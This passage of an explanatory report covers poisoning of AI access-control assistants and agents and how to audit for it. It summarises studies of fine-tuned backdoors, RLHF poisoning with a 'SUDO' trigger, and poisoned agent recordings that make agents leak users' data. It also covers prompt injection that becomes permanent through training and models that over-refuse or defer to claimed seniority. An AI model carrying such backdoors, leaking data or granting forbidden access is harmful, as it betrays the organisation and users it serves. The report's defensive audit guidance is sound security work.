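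Another demonstration used only ten poisoned examples. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on the victim's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The controlled studies used far more poisoned examples, but she too ran the training herself, so her result is weak evidence of how many false tickets an insider would need.

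Her first, harmless test may matter more for access control. She fine-tuned the model to replace one JavaScript coding convention with another, and it did so even when she told it not to. Writing "follow the access policy" into a company assistant's prompt therefore may not override what the model learned from poisoned tickets.

The trigger can be the context a model is working in, not just a secret word. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models with different architectures to insert malicious code when working on particular software projects and behave normally otherwise. A user's department could act as the same kind of trigger in an access assistant.

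### Preference ratings

Many developers next train the model on people's preferences, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator writes a prompt, sees two answers and marks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the marked answer a higher score r. Its loss for each pair is

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If an annotator deliberately marks the worse answer as the better one, the two scores swap places in the formula, and training pushes the reward model to score worse answers higher for prompts of that kind.

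In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, an early study of Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured how many such ratings an attacker would need. They took a public set of ratings in which annotators had chosen the less harmful answer, added the word "SUDO" to some of the prompts, and swapped the annotators' choices for them. On Unix computers, typing "sudo" before a command runs it with administrator powers. Adding the word to a prompt did not make an unpoisoned model's answers more harmful, so the models learned to treat it as a sign of authority from the poisoned ratings.

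The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 212 poisoned conversations, 0.5% of the data, the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the trigger fell from 73% to about 43%. When 5% of the data was poisoned, accuracy on those prompts was 28%, so the model usually scored the harmful answer higher. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74% throughout.

Carrying the effect into the final chat model was much harder. It required poisoning about 5% of the ratings, or some 2,100 conversations, which Rando and Tramèr consider probably impractical. Poisoning 3% was enough when they targeted only prompts about murder, though the effect then spread little to other topics. Requests for administrator rights are also a single topic, so 3% may be the better guide for an attack on access decisions.

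Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Rando and Tramèr suspect the reverse for RLHF, because two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%. That comparison is weak evidence, since the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and they didn't vary the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned ratings fixed. The training methods also differ, because in RLHF the attacker influences only the scores and cannot write the answers that the chat model learns from. I wouldn't use either study to predict how many poisoned ratings it would take to corrupt a company's assistant.

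When the attack did succeed, its effect spread to harmful topics that the poisoned ratings had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data did not cause this spread. An access assistant trained on preferences might similarly extend a false link from payroll files to source code, for example. An investigator who finds a fault in one type of request should therefore test other types.

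Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer did not check the ratings for quality and that the same person wrote each prompt and rated its answers. Giving those jobs to two people would make the attack harder. They also warn that training automatically on feedback from chat users may make it harder to keep the data clean. Inside a company, the equivalent is a thumbs-up button under each of the assistant's replies. If one department's members approve every grant of access and complain about every refusal, they could teach the assistant to favour them without intending an attack.

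### Recorded agent runs

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a ticketing system. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent at work and fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the recordings. Each recording is a series of observations and actions, so a poisoned recording can teach the student to take a harmful action when it observes a trigger.

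Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this kind of poisoning on the benchmarks τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service tasks with tools, and WebArena, where it uses websites. The harmful action was to send the user's private information to an outside server. On τ-Bench, they added poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones and measured how often the agent leaked data when the trigger was present.

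| Poisoned examples | Tasks in which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 200 | 99.7% |

Because of the jump between 80 and 100 poisoned examples, an agent trained on 80 could pass almost every test, then fail nearly every one after a later update adds 20 more. If the company in the example log turned its records into fine-tuning examples, the attacker's 60 false approvals would fall below this jump, but the jump may come at a different number for another task or model. On WebArena, it took 225 poisoned examples to produce any leaks, and 454, about 1% of the data, produced leaks in 99% of tasks.

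Larger models were not more resistant to the poisoning. With 200 poisoned examples, the leak rate was 47% in a model with 3 billion parameters and above 99% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger's wording. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like normal language worked in 98% of tasks, while a random-looking string of similar length worked in 8%. This suggests that an agent would learn a false link to a job title or department name more easily than one to a string of account numbers, though Boisvert and colleagues did not test identity attributes.

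They also tried a different harmful action, making the agent visit a website the attacker controlled. This worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent then completed only 5% of its actual tasks, which users would notice. Leaking data had not disrupted the agent's work in this way. Granting excess access probably wouldn't either, since the requester still gets what the ticket asked for and the agent can close the ticket.

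For a similar reason, rewarding the agent for good results did not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues further trained a poisoned agent by reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. Over three passes, its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while the leak rate stayed above 99%. A help-desk agent rewarded for closing tickets would likewise receive the full reward for closing one by granting rights the policy forbids.

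An attacker may not need access to the training data. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in web pages and tool outputs that the teacher agent would come across. The teacher followed some of them, the system recorded its actions, and the student was trained on the recordings. The same instructions then worked on the student in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 92% of WebArena tasks, compared with 17% and 41% before that training.

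Prompt injection is normally temporary, but this experiment shows how it can become permanent. Suppose somebody writes in a ticket that all staff of a supplier have standing approval, and the teacher agent acts on this and wrongly grants one request. An administrator can reverse that grant. But if the developer trains a new agent on a recording of the run, the new agent may learn to favour the supplier's email domain in every later request. Reversing the grant doesn't remove the recording, so incident responders should also check whether it went into a training set.

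Of the controlled experiments on language models, the one by Boisvert and colleagues most closely resembles the case of an agent that grants access. They list unauthorised permission changes among the actions an attacker could choose instead of leaking data, but they did not test them. Their triggers were planted text rather than true facts such as the user's department.

### Models from outside the organisation

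Most organisations start from a model that someone else has trained, so they inherit any association it learned from poisoned data. Fine-tuning it on clean tickets may not remove the association. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples, the leak rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. The WebArena result is more worrying because the clean examples came from the original poisoned dataset, with the poisoned examples removed. However, poisoned examples had made up a quarter of the original WebArena training data and half of the τ-Bench data, far more than a discreet attacker would use. A weaker association might fade sooner, as the language switch did in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

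Two recent reviews also describe outside models as a source of backdoors. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived adaptation and carried over to new tasks. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an agent model from a public model hub can contain a backdoor that normal functional testing does not reveal.

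Security specialists disagree about how far a buyer can check such a model. In *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026), Semgrep argues that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering in a model's weights, even when the weights are public. The company adds that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. A critic replied in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, on the personal blog flyingpenguin, that a malicious fine-tuned copy is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A buyer who checks the hash against the official release will notice the substitution. The critic also points out that every detection method needs some access to the model, which open weights provide and closed services do not.

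They are partly talking about different attacks. A hash check protects against a tampered copy, and any organisation that downloads models should do one. It doesn't help if the original developer's training data was poisoned, because the official file then contains the backdoor too. *Agents of Chaos* says more generally that signatures and lineage records make a model's history clearer but do not establish that it behaves safely. Better detection may eventually narrow the disagreement, and Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes groundwork for a scanner that would test the trained model.

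### Triggers that are missing from the data

A model may have a backdoor triggered by a particular email domain even if an auditor searches the training data for that domain and finds nothing. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bouaziz and colleagues used an optimisation method to construct training text that taught a model how to respond to certain prompts, although those prompts never appeared in the text. Souly and colleagues point out that data filtering alone cannot rule out this kind of backdoor.

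A model might also respond to a trigger that was absent from the poisoned examples, because it generalises from the ones that were present. Researchers call this an inductive backdoor. For example, if the poisoned examples grant privileged access to staff from three subsidiaries of the same parent company, the model might extend that access to a fourth that no example mentions, because it learned from its pretraining text that the four belong together. A classifier that treats each email domain as an unrelated category has no basis for this inference. The example is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to search the training data for related names as well as exact ones, and to test the model's decisions directly even when the search finds nothing.

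### Models that are meant to answer by role

Developers, as well as attackers, can train a model to link user attributes with privileges. For example, a developer may want an assistant to answer payroll questions from payroll staff and refuse the same questions from everyone else. The fine-tuning data for such a model contains the same request many times with different roles, with an answer for each permitted role and a refusal for the others.

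A developer can train a model to refuse a request by default and answer it when the prompt includes "role: payroll manager". Souly and colleagues built a poisoned dataset with nearly the same design, which taught the model to refuse a harmful request when it appeared alone and answer it when the trigger followed. The training method, the form of the examples and the resulting behaviour are alike in both cases, which differ only in whether someone with the authority to do so approved the link.

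An attacker can hide false examples more easily in a role-based assistant's training data than in a general-purpose assistant's. An example that releases salary details because of the reader's department would look odd in general-purpose data, but role-based data contains thousands of legitimate examples that do this. A false one for warehouse supervisors differs from them by a word or two, and a reviewer can recognise it as false only by checking it against a list of which roles may see what. If the company never wrote such a list because it expected the model to learn the rules from past tickets, the reviewer cannot make this check.

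Attacking a role-based model may also take fewer poisoned examples. The model has already learned that roles decide who gets an answer, so the attacker only has to change which roles qualify. Rose and colleagues found that groups with more genuine positive labels were easier to poison, which is consistent with this, but they studied linear models on census data. I would treat the idea as a guess until someone tests it on a language model.

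Some designs could use a credential, such as a key phrase, instead of a role to unlock restricted answers. This is in effect a deliberate backdoor. A method that recovers triggers from a trained model might find both the developer's key and an attacker's, and nothing in the model would show which is which. The developer therefore needs a record of every intended key, kept outside the model and its training data. A typed key also works for anyone who learns it, whether or not the model has been poisoned.

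A separate program can avoid part of this problem by checking the user's role against the directory and withholding restricted documents from the model. The model then cannot reveal a salary file it never received, whatever it has learned about warehouse supervisors. This doesn't help if the company fine-tuned the model on the salary data, because the weights may then contain the restricted information, and only the model's learned behaviour would prevent it from revealing that information to the wrong users.

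## Why accuracy tests miss it and what to measure instead

Before deploying a model, developers usually test it on held-back data and report its accuracy, the percentage of its decisions that match the recorded ones. Suppose the company in the example log has a clean test set of 10,000 requests in the same proportions as the original log. The set contains 400 privileged requests, 8 of them from Logistics. A poisoned model that approves all 8 makes at most 8 additional errors, which lowers its accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

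A fall in accuracy from 95.00% to 94.92% would look like ordinary variation. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, its score on a random sample of 10,000 requests has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.08-point fall.

### When the test set comes from the same log

Many developers have no clean test set. They often test on a random fifth of the log, as in the DLBAC experiments, so an attacker who corrupts the log also corrupts the test set. With the 60 false approvals included, a random 10,000 records contain about 20 privileged requests from Logistics, about 12 of them labelled "approve". A poisoned model that approves all 20 matches 12 of the labels, while an unpoisoned model that refuses all 20 matches 8. The poisoned model scores about 0.04 percentage points higher overall, so a developer choosing between the two on accuracy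 would pick it.

Breaking the score down by department doesn't help if the test labels are false. On the Logistics slice, the poisoned model would score 60% and the clean one 40%. A team that later removed the false records from the training data but kept the old test set would see the Logistics score fall, and might undo the repair.

### Why nobody complains

Once the model is in use, an employee who can't open a file they need will normally report it. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou), which describes a tool for diagnosing wrongly refused access, observes that users contact administrators about refusals but rarely notice or complain about excess permissions. Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) report the same from their experience managing access at several companies, in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*. Excess permissions often go unnoticed until a permission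 review, a simulated attack by a red team, or a real incident. The number of complaints is therefore a rough measure of false denials but gives almost no information about false permits. Complaints may even fall if a poisoned model grants more requests than its predecessor.

The requests themselves also look normal, because they need only truthful attributes. Jagielski and colleagues call subpopulation attacks extremely stealthy for this reason.

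A reviewer who checks a false permit may still accept it, because an explanation tool could list "department" as the most influential field for both legitimate grants and false permits.

People also tend to adopt a model's preferences. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which participants paired with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), Groschupp, Lain and colleagues asked smartphone users to decide which permissions apps should get, then showed them a language model's decisions and reasons. When the model had disagreed with them, users preferred its choice 49% of the time. Many of these changes were probably sensible, since the model was often more cautious than the user. But a poisoned model can also give reasons that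 are easy to accept, such as "she works in Logistics."

### Retraining on the model's own approvals

Suppose the company lets the poisoned model decide another 50,000 requests in the same proportions as before, and adds its decisions to the log. Honest approvers would have granted 2 of the 40 new privileged requests from Logistics, but the model grants all 40. The slice now contains 102 approvals out of 140. Retraining on this log raises the model's estimate for the slice from 62% to about 73%.

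Occasional human corrections would not reverse this, because reviewers would have to overturn 33 of the 40 new grants to bring the slice below the 50% threshold.

After this one round, deleting the attacker's records is no longer enough. Without the 60 false approvals, the slice still has 42 approvals out of 80, or 52.5%, so a model retrained on it would keep granting the requests. A search for tampered entries would miss the 40 new approvals, because no attacker wrote them and they accurately record what the system did.

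The test data gets worse too. A test set of 10,000 requests drawn only from the new records would contain 8 privileged requests from Logistics, all labeled "approve". On those 8 requests, the poisoned model would score 100% and an unpoisoned one 0%.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes both problems in systems that suggest items to users. Only the suggested items receive feedback, so adding that feedback to the training data amplifies bias, and adding it to the test set reinforces the bias in the evaluation.

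A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests how far such a loop can go. The recommender started out unbiased, but each positive decision made a positive outcome 20% more likely and each negative decision made it 20% less likely. As the model retrained on these outcomes, its predictions drifted for about 10,000 steps, then settled with errors of about 0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other, roughly the size of the decisions' effect on outcomes. An access log records the decision itself as the outcome, so the drift may have no such limit.

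A company can break the loop by recording who or what made each decision and leaving the model's decisions out of the training and test data. This works less well where people make the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation, because they may be copying it.

### Dependence on identity without an attacker

A learned link between a department and privileged access may come from an attack or from years of administrators granting too much access, which appears to be common. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which administrators fixing wrongly refused access introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of cases. In their own trial of a tool for making such fixes, 20 participants worked on five real cases. Insecure fixes fell from 44% without the tool to 2% with it, because the tool lists the possible fixes and shows what other access each one would allow.

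In one of their examples, a volunteer needs to read a single year's applications. The administrator could write a rule for that folder alone, but it is easier to add the volunteer to the staff group, which gives her access to everything that staff can see. Groschupp and colleagues also found that users tend to grant too many permissions, so a language model that strictly followed their stated preferences could make less safe decisions. An organisation's past decisions are therefore a poor standard for judging its model, even if nobody has tampered with them.

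A language model may also treat people differently before a company has trained it on any tickets. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, varied only the description of the customer across 121 versions, and sent each prompt five times. With no description, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system "based in Tibet". The model also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases.

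CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training for political conformity may have given certain names negative associations. The result calls for some caution because another language model judged the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated. Some differences among the 121 descriptions would also arise by chance, although CrowdStrike reports that several were statistically significant. The result is still a good example of a model whose output depends on a fact about the customer that is irrelevant to the task.

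Claims of authority can have a similar effect, often in the opposite direction from the one an attacker would want. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from students defending computer systems in an American competition. The models, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by stating that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. Students may have mentioned their authorisation more often when the task looked suspicious, which would explain part of the gap. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But if they reran only the refused prompts, chance could turn refusals into answers and not the reverse, so the drop probably overstates the effect.

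In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison by sending the same prompts with and without a statement of the user's role. They tested four small open-weight models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. In one experiment, the models had to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs when the prompt gave no role, and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a national supreme court. In German, the same claim raised refusals from 25.6% to only 28.5%. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing in any language, with or without the claim.

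Seniority can also make a model more compliant. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, simulated conversations between people of unequal rank, such as a chief financial officer and an accountant, in which one asked the other for something unsafe. All six models complied more often when the senior person asked. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from the senior person and 5.2% from the junior person, and for Qwen 2.5 the rates were 11.5% and 8.1%. The differences are small, and the language model that judged compliance agreed with human annotators in only about 80% of cases. But the same tendency in an access assistant could lead to false permits, since users will often tell it things like "I'm the CFO".

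Some of these effects appear to fade as models improve. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 15 descriptions of a person's gender, race, religion or disability. The descriptions mattered less in more capable models, and the choice of model and task mattered more. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. But the Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of such descriptions, though they did not test job titles or departments.

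An auditor therefore needs a baseline from the same model, task and language. For a fine-tuned assistant, the obvious choice is the model before fine-tuning, tested on the same requests. If that model already favours the department, the company's tickets are probably not the original source. If the preference appears only after fine-tuning, the tickets are the likely source, though the cause could still be years of over-granting rather than poisoning. The baseline only helps the auditor trace the fault, and a grant that the policy forbids needs fixing wherever the fault came from.

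### What to measure

For each slice, the auditor should compare the model's decisions with the policy and measure two error rates. The false-permit rate is the share of forbidden requests that the model grants, and the false-denial rate is the share of allowed requests that it refuses. Both are necessary because a model that refuses every request has a false-permit rate of zero.

The choice of slice matters just as much. The next table uses the original 50,000 requests in the example log and treats the honest approvers' decisions as the policy. As in the earlier calculation, Logistics made 960 ordinary requests, and approvers granted 90% of ordinary requests in every department. The model's only errors are granting 38 privileged requests from Logistics that it should have refused.

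| Requests counted | Forbidden by the policy | Wrongly granted | False-permit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 6,600 | 38 | 0.6% |
| All privileged requests | 1,800 | 38 | 2.1% |
| All requests from Logistics | 134 | 38 | 28% |
| Privileged requests from Logistics | 38 | 38 | 100% |

Even a report limited to privileged requests would show an error rate of 2.1%. The fault is obvious only when the auditor breaks the results down by both department and request sensitivity. Rose and colleagues found that groups differ widely in how easy they are to poison, so a good result for one department is little evidence that another is safe.

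A single summary score can hide the same information. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models answer database questions only for users whose role permits it. It scored refusals with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. On one dataset, a system built on Mistral-7B and another built on DeepSeek-R1 both scored 0.705. Judging by the underlying figures, the first let through about 40% of forbidden requests and the second about 27%, but 32% of the second system's refusals were wrong, compared with 14% of the first's. Nobody had poisoned either system, which is another reason to measure a baseline.

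The same study shows a useful way to label test requests. Klisura and colleagues wrote a policy for each of four roles, listing the tables and columns that the role could see. A conventional program then labelled a question "permit" if those tables and columns were enough to answer it and "deny" otherwise. The labels didn't depend on past decisions, so a corrupted log could not have affected them. Klisura and colleagues acknowledge that real policies are often incomplete, overlapping or ambiguous. Groschupp and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by sorting requests into three kinds: those that the user's task clearly required, those that clearly overstepped it, and those that depended on personal preference. They set no expected answer for the last kind. An auditor can likewise leave requests unlabelled when the written policy doesn't settle them, and ask the policy's owner about them.

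Old requests are convenient test cases, but they don't cover every access decision. Xiang and colleagues built a tool that compares a web application's access decisions before and after a configuration change and lists every request whose result differs. On deployed systems, replaying past requests revealed up to 80% of the effects of changes they deliberately introduced. Generating every combination of user, resource and action revealed all of them. They tested written configurations, but a learned model has the same problem. If nobody in Logistics has ever asked for the payroll database, replaying old requests can't show what would happen if someone did.

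Their before-and-after comparison also works for retraining. An auditor can run the old and new models on the same generated requests, pick out those that the old model refused and the new one granted, and group them by department, job title and email domain. A cluster in one department would show up even if overall accuracy had not changed.

### How many requests a slice needs

Suppose the model's true false-permit rate in a slice is f, and the auditor submits n independent requests that the policy forbids. The probability that the model refuses all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean result excludes a rate of f or higher with 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

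n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

If the model wrongly grants one of the requests, the auditor can still exclude a given rate but needs a larger sample.

| False-permit rate to exclude | Requests needed with no false permits | Requests needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The 8 privileged Logistics requests in the clean test set would be enough to expose a model that grants all of them, if somebody checked them separately. They would be much less reliable for detecting a weaker association. Even if the policy forbade all 8, a model that wrongly granted one in five such requests would still refuse all 8 about 17% of the time. Finding 59 forbidden privileged requests from Logistics would take a random sample of about 78,000 ordinary requests. The whole log contains fewer than that, so the auditor has to write or generate the forbidden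 requests.

Checking many slices raises the number of requests again. With 30 departments and five kinds of privileged request, there are 150 slices, so testing each with 59 requests takes 8,850. But if every slice had a false-permit rate of 5%, about seven of them would pass by luck. Keeping the chance of any such pass below 5% takes 157 requests per slice, or 23,550 in total. A conventional classifier can process that many quickly. If the cost is too high with a language model, the auditor could start with the most sensitive resources.

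These figures assume that the requests are different. A classifier always gives the same answer to the same request, so 59 copies count as one test. The auditor should vary the job title, seniority, resource and time within the slice, keeping to combinations that the policy forbids. A language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so repeating a prompt measures how consistent the model is on that request, but it doesn't replace testing other requests.

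Comparing a slice with a baseline usually takes more requests than ruling out a high rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 140 separate requests in each group. A rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 in each. Kucherenko and colleagues used 200 prompts for each combination of model, topic and role, and acknowledge that this was too few to give reliable results where refusals were rare. Counterfactual attribute tests, which submit the same request twice with only the department changed, often require fewer requests because differences between requests no longer affect the comparison.

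## Auditing the training data

An audit of the training data searches for the false records themselves and works best in a fixed order. The auditor first lists everything that writes to the training set, then checks whether anyone has altered the data, compares approval rates between groups, and finally runs automated filters. The early steps need little statistics and can turn up an earlier version of the data that the auditor has reason to trust, which makes the later steps much more effective.

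### What writes to the training set

A learned access model rarely trains on a single file. More often a script joins several sources, and different people can change each one. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Source | Who can usually change it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket history | Requesters, approvers, administrators of the ticketing system | Backups, notification emails, gaps in the ticket numbers |
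| HR attributes | HR staff, managers, software that synchronises directories | Dated personnel records |
| Reviewers' labels | Reviewers, and whoever writes their instructions | A second reviewer's labels on a sample |
| The model's own past decisions | Anyone who can submit requests | The written policy |
| Purchased data | The supplier and its contractors | The supplier's original files |

Auditors can easily overlook changes to HR attributes because they don't look like changes to decisions. Many logs store only a user's ID, and the script that builds the training set looks up the department. If somebody edits the personnel table so that a group of system administrators appears under Logistics, their old, legitimate approvals will appear in the training set as Logistics approvals, although nobody has changed a ticket. An ordinary reorganisation can do the same thing by accident. The auditor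 should check that the script uses the department each person had on the day of the decision.

The script also belongs on the list. If it drops incomplete tickets, for example, it may drop mostly refusals. Losing 36 refusals from the Logistics slice had the same effect on the approval rate as adding 36 false approvals.

The model's past decisions need particular care because they let people outside the data team influence training. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes this risk in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Detectors that protect industrial control systems often retrain on data from normal operation to keep up with gradual changes. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected, so that the detector later misses a real attack.

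A more recent test involved malware detectors, which security companies retrain on the huge numbers of new files they receive every day. Attackers can submit files too. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) disguised malicious programs by adding components from harmless ones, then added them to a detector's training data labeled "benign". The most damaging version added only two imported functions or libraries to each file. At a poisoning rate of 2.85%, the detector's recall, the share of malicious files it catches, fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Performance stayed stable when the disguised files had their correct labels. The wrong labels caused the damage, so the step that assigns labels is the one to protect. In an access log, that step is usually the approver's decision.

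The fall in recall makes the attack look somewhat worse than it was. The detector's AUC, which measures how well its scores separate malicious from harmless files across all thresholds, was 0.992 both before and after. The threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. So retraining mostly made the detector less likely to call a file malicious. Dolejš and colleagues also tested only one round of poisoning, on a subset of 12,500 files, so their figures don't show what happens over months of retraining.

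### Checking who changed what

Provenance is the record of where a training example came from, who wrote or changed it, and when. The basic tools are hashes, which show whether a file has changed, and digital signatures, which show whose key signed it. A person signs a file's hash with a private key that only they should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The most detailed official advice is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which America's National Security Agency published in May 2025 with CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. For the training data of an access model, its main recommendations come to this:

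- Keep the history of the data in a signed, append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but not alter old ones.
- Sign the original version, and have whoever makes a later change sign that change.
- Store an updated record as a new entry, with a note of what changed.
- Check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, stop the training and audit the whole database.
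- Ask suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no data they know to be compromised.

NSA acknowledges that an organisation may need to delete old material, which an append-only ledger makes awkward. A company that must erase former employees' personal data, for example, could remove each record but keep its hash and the reason for the deletion.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), a preprint about a model that recognises vehicles by sound, gives a more concrete design for detecting changes to training data. Changing the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car" made the model mistake about 96% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. To detect such changes, Dahme uses a Merkle tree, which reduces a whole dataset to one hash. The software hashes each record together with its label, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single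 hash, the root, remains. Changing any label changes the root. The developer signs the root, and the training program recomputes it and stops if the result doesn't match the signed one.

Each record's hash in an access log should cover the requester's attributes, the resource, the decision, the approver and the time. The poisoned example log has 50,060 records, so checking that one of them belongs to the signed version takes about 16 further hashes. Publishing the root hash somewhere the data team cannot edit would stop an insider from quietly replacing both the data and the root hash.

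These checks catch only changes made after the log is signed. Suppose the company signs its log every Friday. If someone with database access turns 18 Logistics refusals into approvals the following Monday, the root no longer matches. If the same person makes the changes on Thursday, the company signs them with the rest of the log. Dahme rates signed pipelines an unqualified "yes" for catching changed labels, but this is his own assessment and doesn't hold for changes made before signing. His threat model also includes malicious insiders and compromised labelling contractors, who may be authorized to sign what they produce.

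An approver who knowingly grants 36 improper requests, or an intruder who has taken over the approver's account, creates 36 authentic records with valid signatures. The NSA similarly notes that content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to media files, cannot by themselves establish that the content is true. Signing a dataset that is already poisoned also helps preserve the poisoned records, because later checks will confirm that the data hasn't changed.

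Signatures still help an auditor find an insider's false records, because they tie each record to a key. The auditor can compare the current log with the last trusted version, list everything added or changed since, and count the entries by signer. If one approver's key signed all 60 new Logistics approvals, that is a good reason to talk to the approver. The auditor can't trace changes to a signer this way if the log records only "system" or a shared account as the author, and the audit should report that as a separate fault.

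### Comparing approval rates

Next, the auditor divides the log into slices and looks for unusually high approval rates. This step requires only counts, not signatures. In the poisoned example log, approvers appear to have granted 62 of 100 privileged requests from Logistics, compared with 198 of 1,960 (10.1%) from everyone else.

The usual test for a difference between two rates is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

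Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests, and p is the approval rate of both groups combined. The result is the number of standard errors between the two rates, which is about 15 for Logistics.

An auditor who tests a single slice usually treats a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant, because chance alone produces a value that extreme only 5% of the time. Across 10,000 slices, chance would produce about 500 such values. To keep the probability of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor can divide 5% by the number of slices, which raises the threshold to about 4.6, still far below the z for logistics.

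The next table shows what the test would find if the attacker had added fewer records.

| False approvals added | Logistics approval rate | z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 1.2 |
| 15 | 31% | 4.9 |
| 36 | 50% | 10.7 |
| 60 | 62% | 15.2 |

This test can't detect five false approvals, but they leave the slice's approval rate at 16%, well short of the 50% at which the model starts granting everything. An attack on this slice therefore becomes detectable long before it fully succeeds. An attack too small to detect can still do some harm. Five false approvals multiply the odds of approval by 3.5, so if a request from Logistics had other features that made a clean model rate it at 25%, the poisoned model could rate it at 54%.

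Small slices give much less protection. Suppose a team has made only four privileged requests, all refused, and the attacker adds four approvals, raising the slice's approval rate to 50%. At the company's usual 10% rate, four or more approvals out of eight would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time, so about 50 of every 10,000 slices that size would look at least as suspicious. The model may learn nothing from eight records, but the auditor can't assume that. The formula for z is also unreliable for slices this small, so the auditor should use an exact method such as Fisher's test, which calculates the probability directly from the counts.

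An email domain that the attacker has registered would form a new slice with no refusals. At a 10% approval rate, six approvals out of six would happen by chance one time in a million, rare enough to stand out among 10,000 slices, but five out of five would not stand out. It is simpler to list every attribute value that has appeared since the last trusted version and check its privileged approvals by hand.

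Approval rates are also a poor way to detect missing records. If 36 Logistics refusals disappear, the slice has 2 approvals out of 4, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But the number of requests has dropped from 40 to 4. The auditor should therefore compare counts as well as rates, ideally checking the counts against a source the training script doesn't use, such as the ticketing system's numbering.

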